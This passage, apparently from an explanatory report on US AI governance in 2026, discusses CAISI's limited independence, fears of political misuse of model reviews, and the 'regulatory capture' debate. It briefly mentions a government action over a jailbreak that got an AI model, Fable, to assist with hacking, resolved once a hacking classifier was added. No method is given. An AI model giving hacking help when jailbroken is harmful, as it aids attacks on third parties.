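CAISI never had much formal independence, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. But it had NIST's reputation for careful measurement and some distance from the White House. It lacked a permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people quoted by ABC News therefore thought moving closer to Trump might bring it influence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that they would use it to police opinions.

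The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy dates the instruction to stop to a few days after Trump signed the June order, but CAISI released reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction either came later or did not at first apply to Chinese models. By August members of Congress were asking about it. When CAISI scored Chinese models on political questions in 2025, it published the results, so people could object that a security agency was grading speech. If the centre scored an American model this way now, it would probably not publish the results.

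### Whether officials have used the review against opinions

Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress that it was "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and cited Trump's order against "woke AI". He also imagined the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He gave no example of either happening.

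The public episodes point the other way. The Commerce Department acted on Fable over a hacking jailbreak and relented once a hacking classifier was in place. The administration also asked OpenAI for a delay, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's contract terms when Anthropic refused them. That similar treatment is evidence against the idea that the June directive was revenge on Anthropic for its refusal. But OpenAI got a request and a two-week wait, while Anthropic got a legal order that shut down its products on thin evidence, in the same year that Trump had called it a "woke company". A grudge may have affected how harshly officials acted even if hacking was their real reason for acting.

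Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He probably meant security in a vague sense, but the remark deserves some suspicion because Andreessen had warned in 2023 that "alignment" would serve as the cover for thought control. If a Democratic commerce secretary had told a company that its chatbot could return to the market once it was aligned with American interests, Cruz and Jordan would have sent subpoenas.

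Evidence of political misuse would be hard for outsiders to find. Order 14319 works through contracts, which leave paperwork, and a vendor can decline to bid. But a developer that needs permission to launch its main product would have far more to lose by complaining than a vendor negotiating a single contract, and much of its discussion with the government would be classified. Figures of the kind De Mooy proposes would help, because people would ask why if one company's models always took the full 30 days and a rival's took three.

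### From "censorship" to "regulatory capture"

Opponents of oversight have mostly moved on from the censorship claim to another objection. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, usually by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks, who had warned of "Orwellian AI" a year earlier, was now objecting on grounds of competition.

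The objection isn't new. Andreessen's account of private meetings in 2024 alleged both regulatory capture and government control. The capture claim is now more useful to critics, because a scheme limited to hacking gives them nothing to quote about speech, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI's support for the May draft was on record.

The administration's own scheme gives the capture argument some support, since a few large companies have read the framework and the government helps choose who gets the strongest models early. But a company that had captured its regulator would not expect to lose its main product for 19 days. The exemption for open-weight models also favours Meta and Nvidia, which have campaigned against early restrictions on such models, over Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei wants a law covering every frontier developer, which would remove the advantage of having seen the secret framework.

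Both camps have money at stake. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that the May draft would have covered, and Sacks is an investor. Their financial interests don't make them wrong about the burden of testing, which would fall harder on a start-up than on a firm that can assign a team of engineers to the government's evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. In 2026, the most prominent warning about officials dictating what chatbots say came from a liberal think tank and concerned an administration that had come to office promising to stop this.
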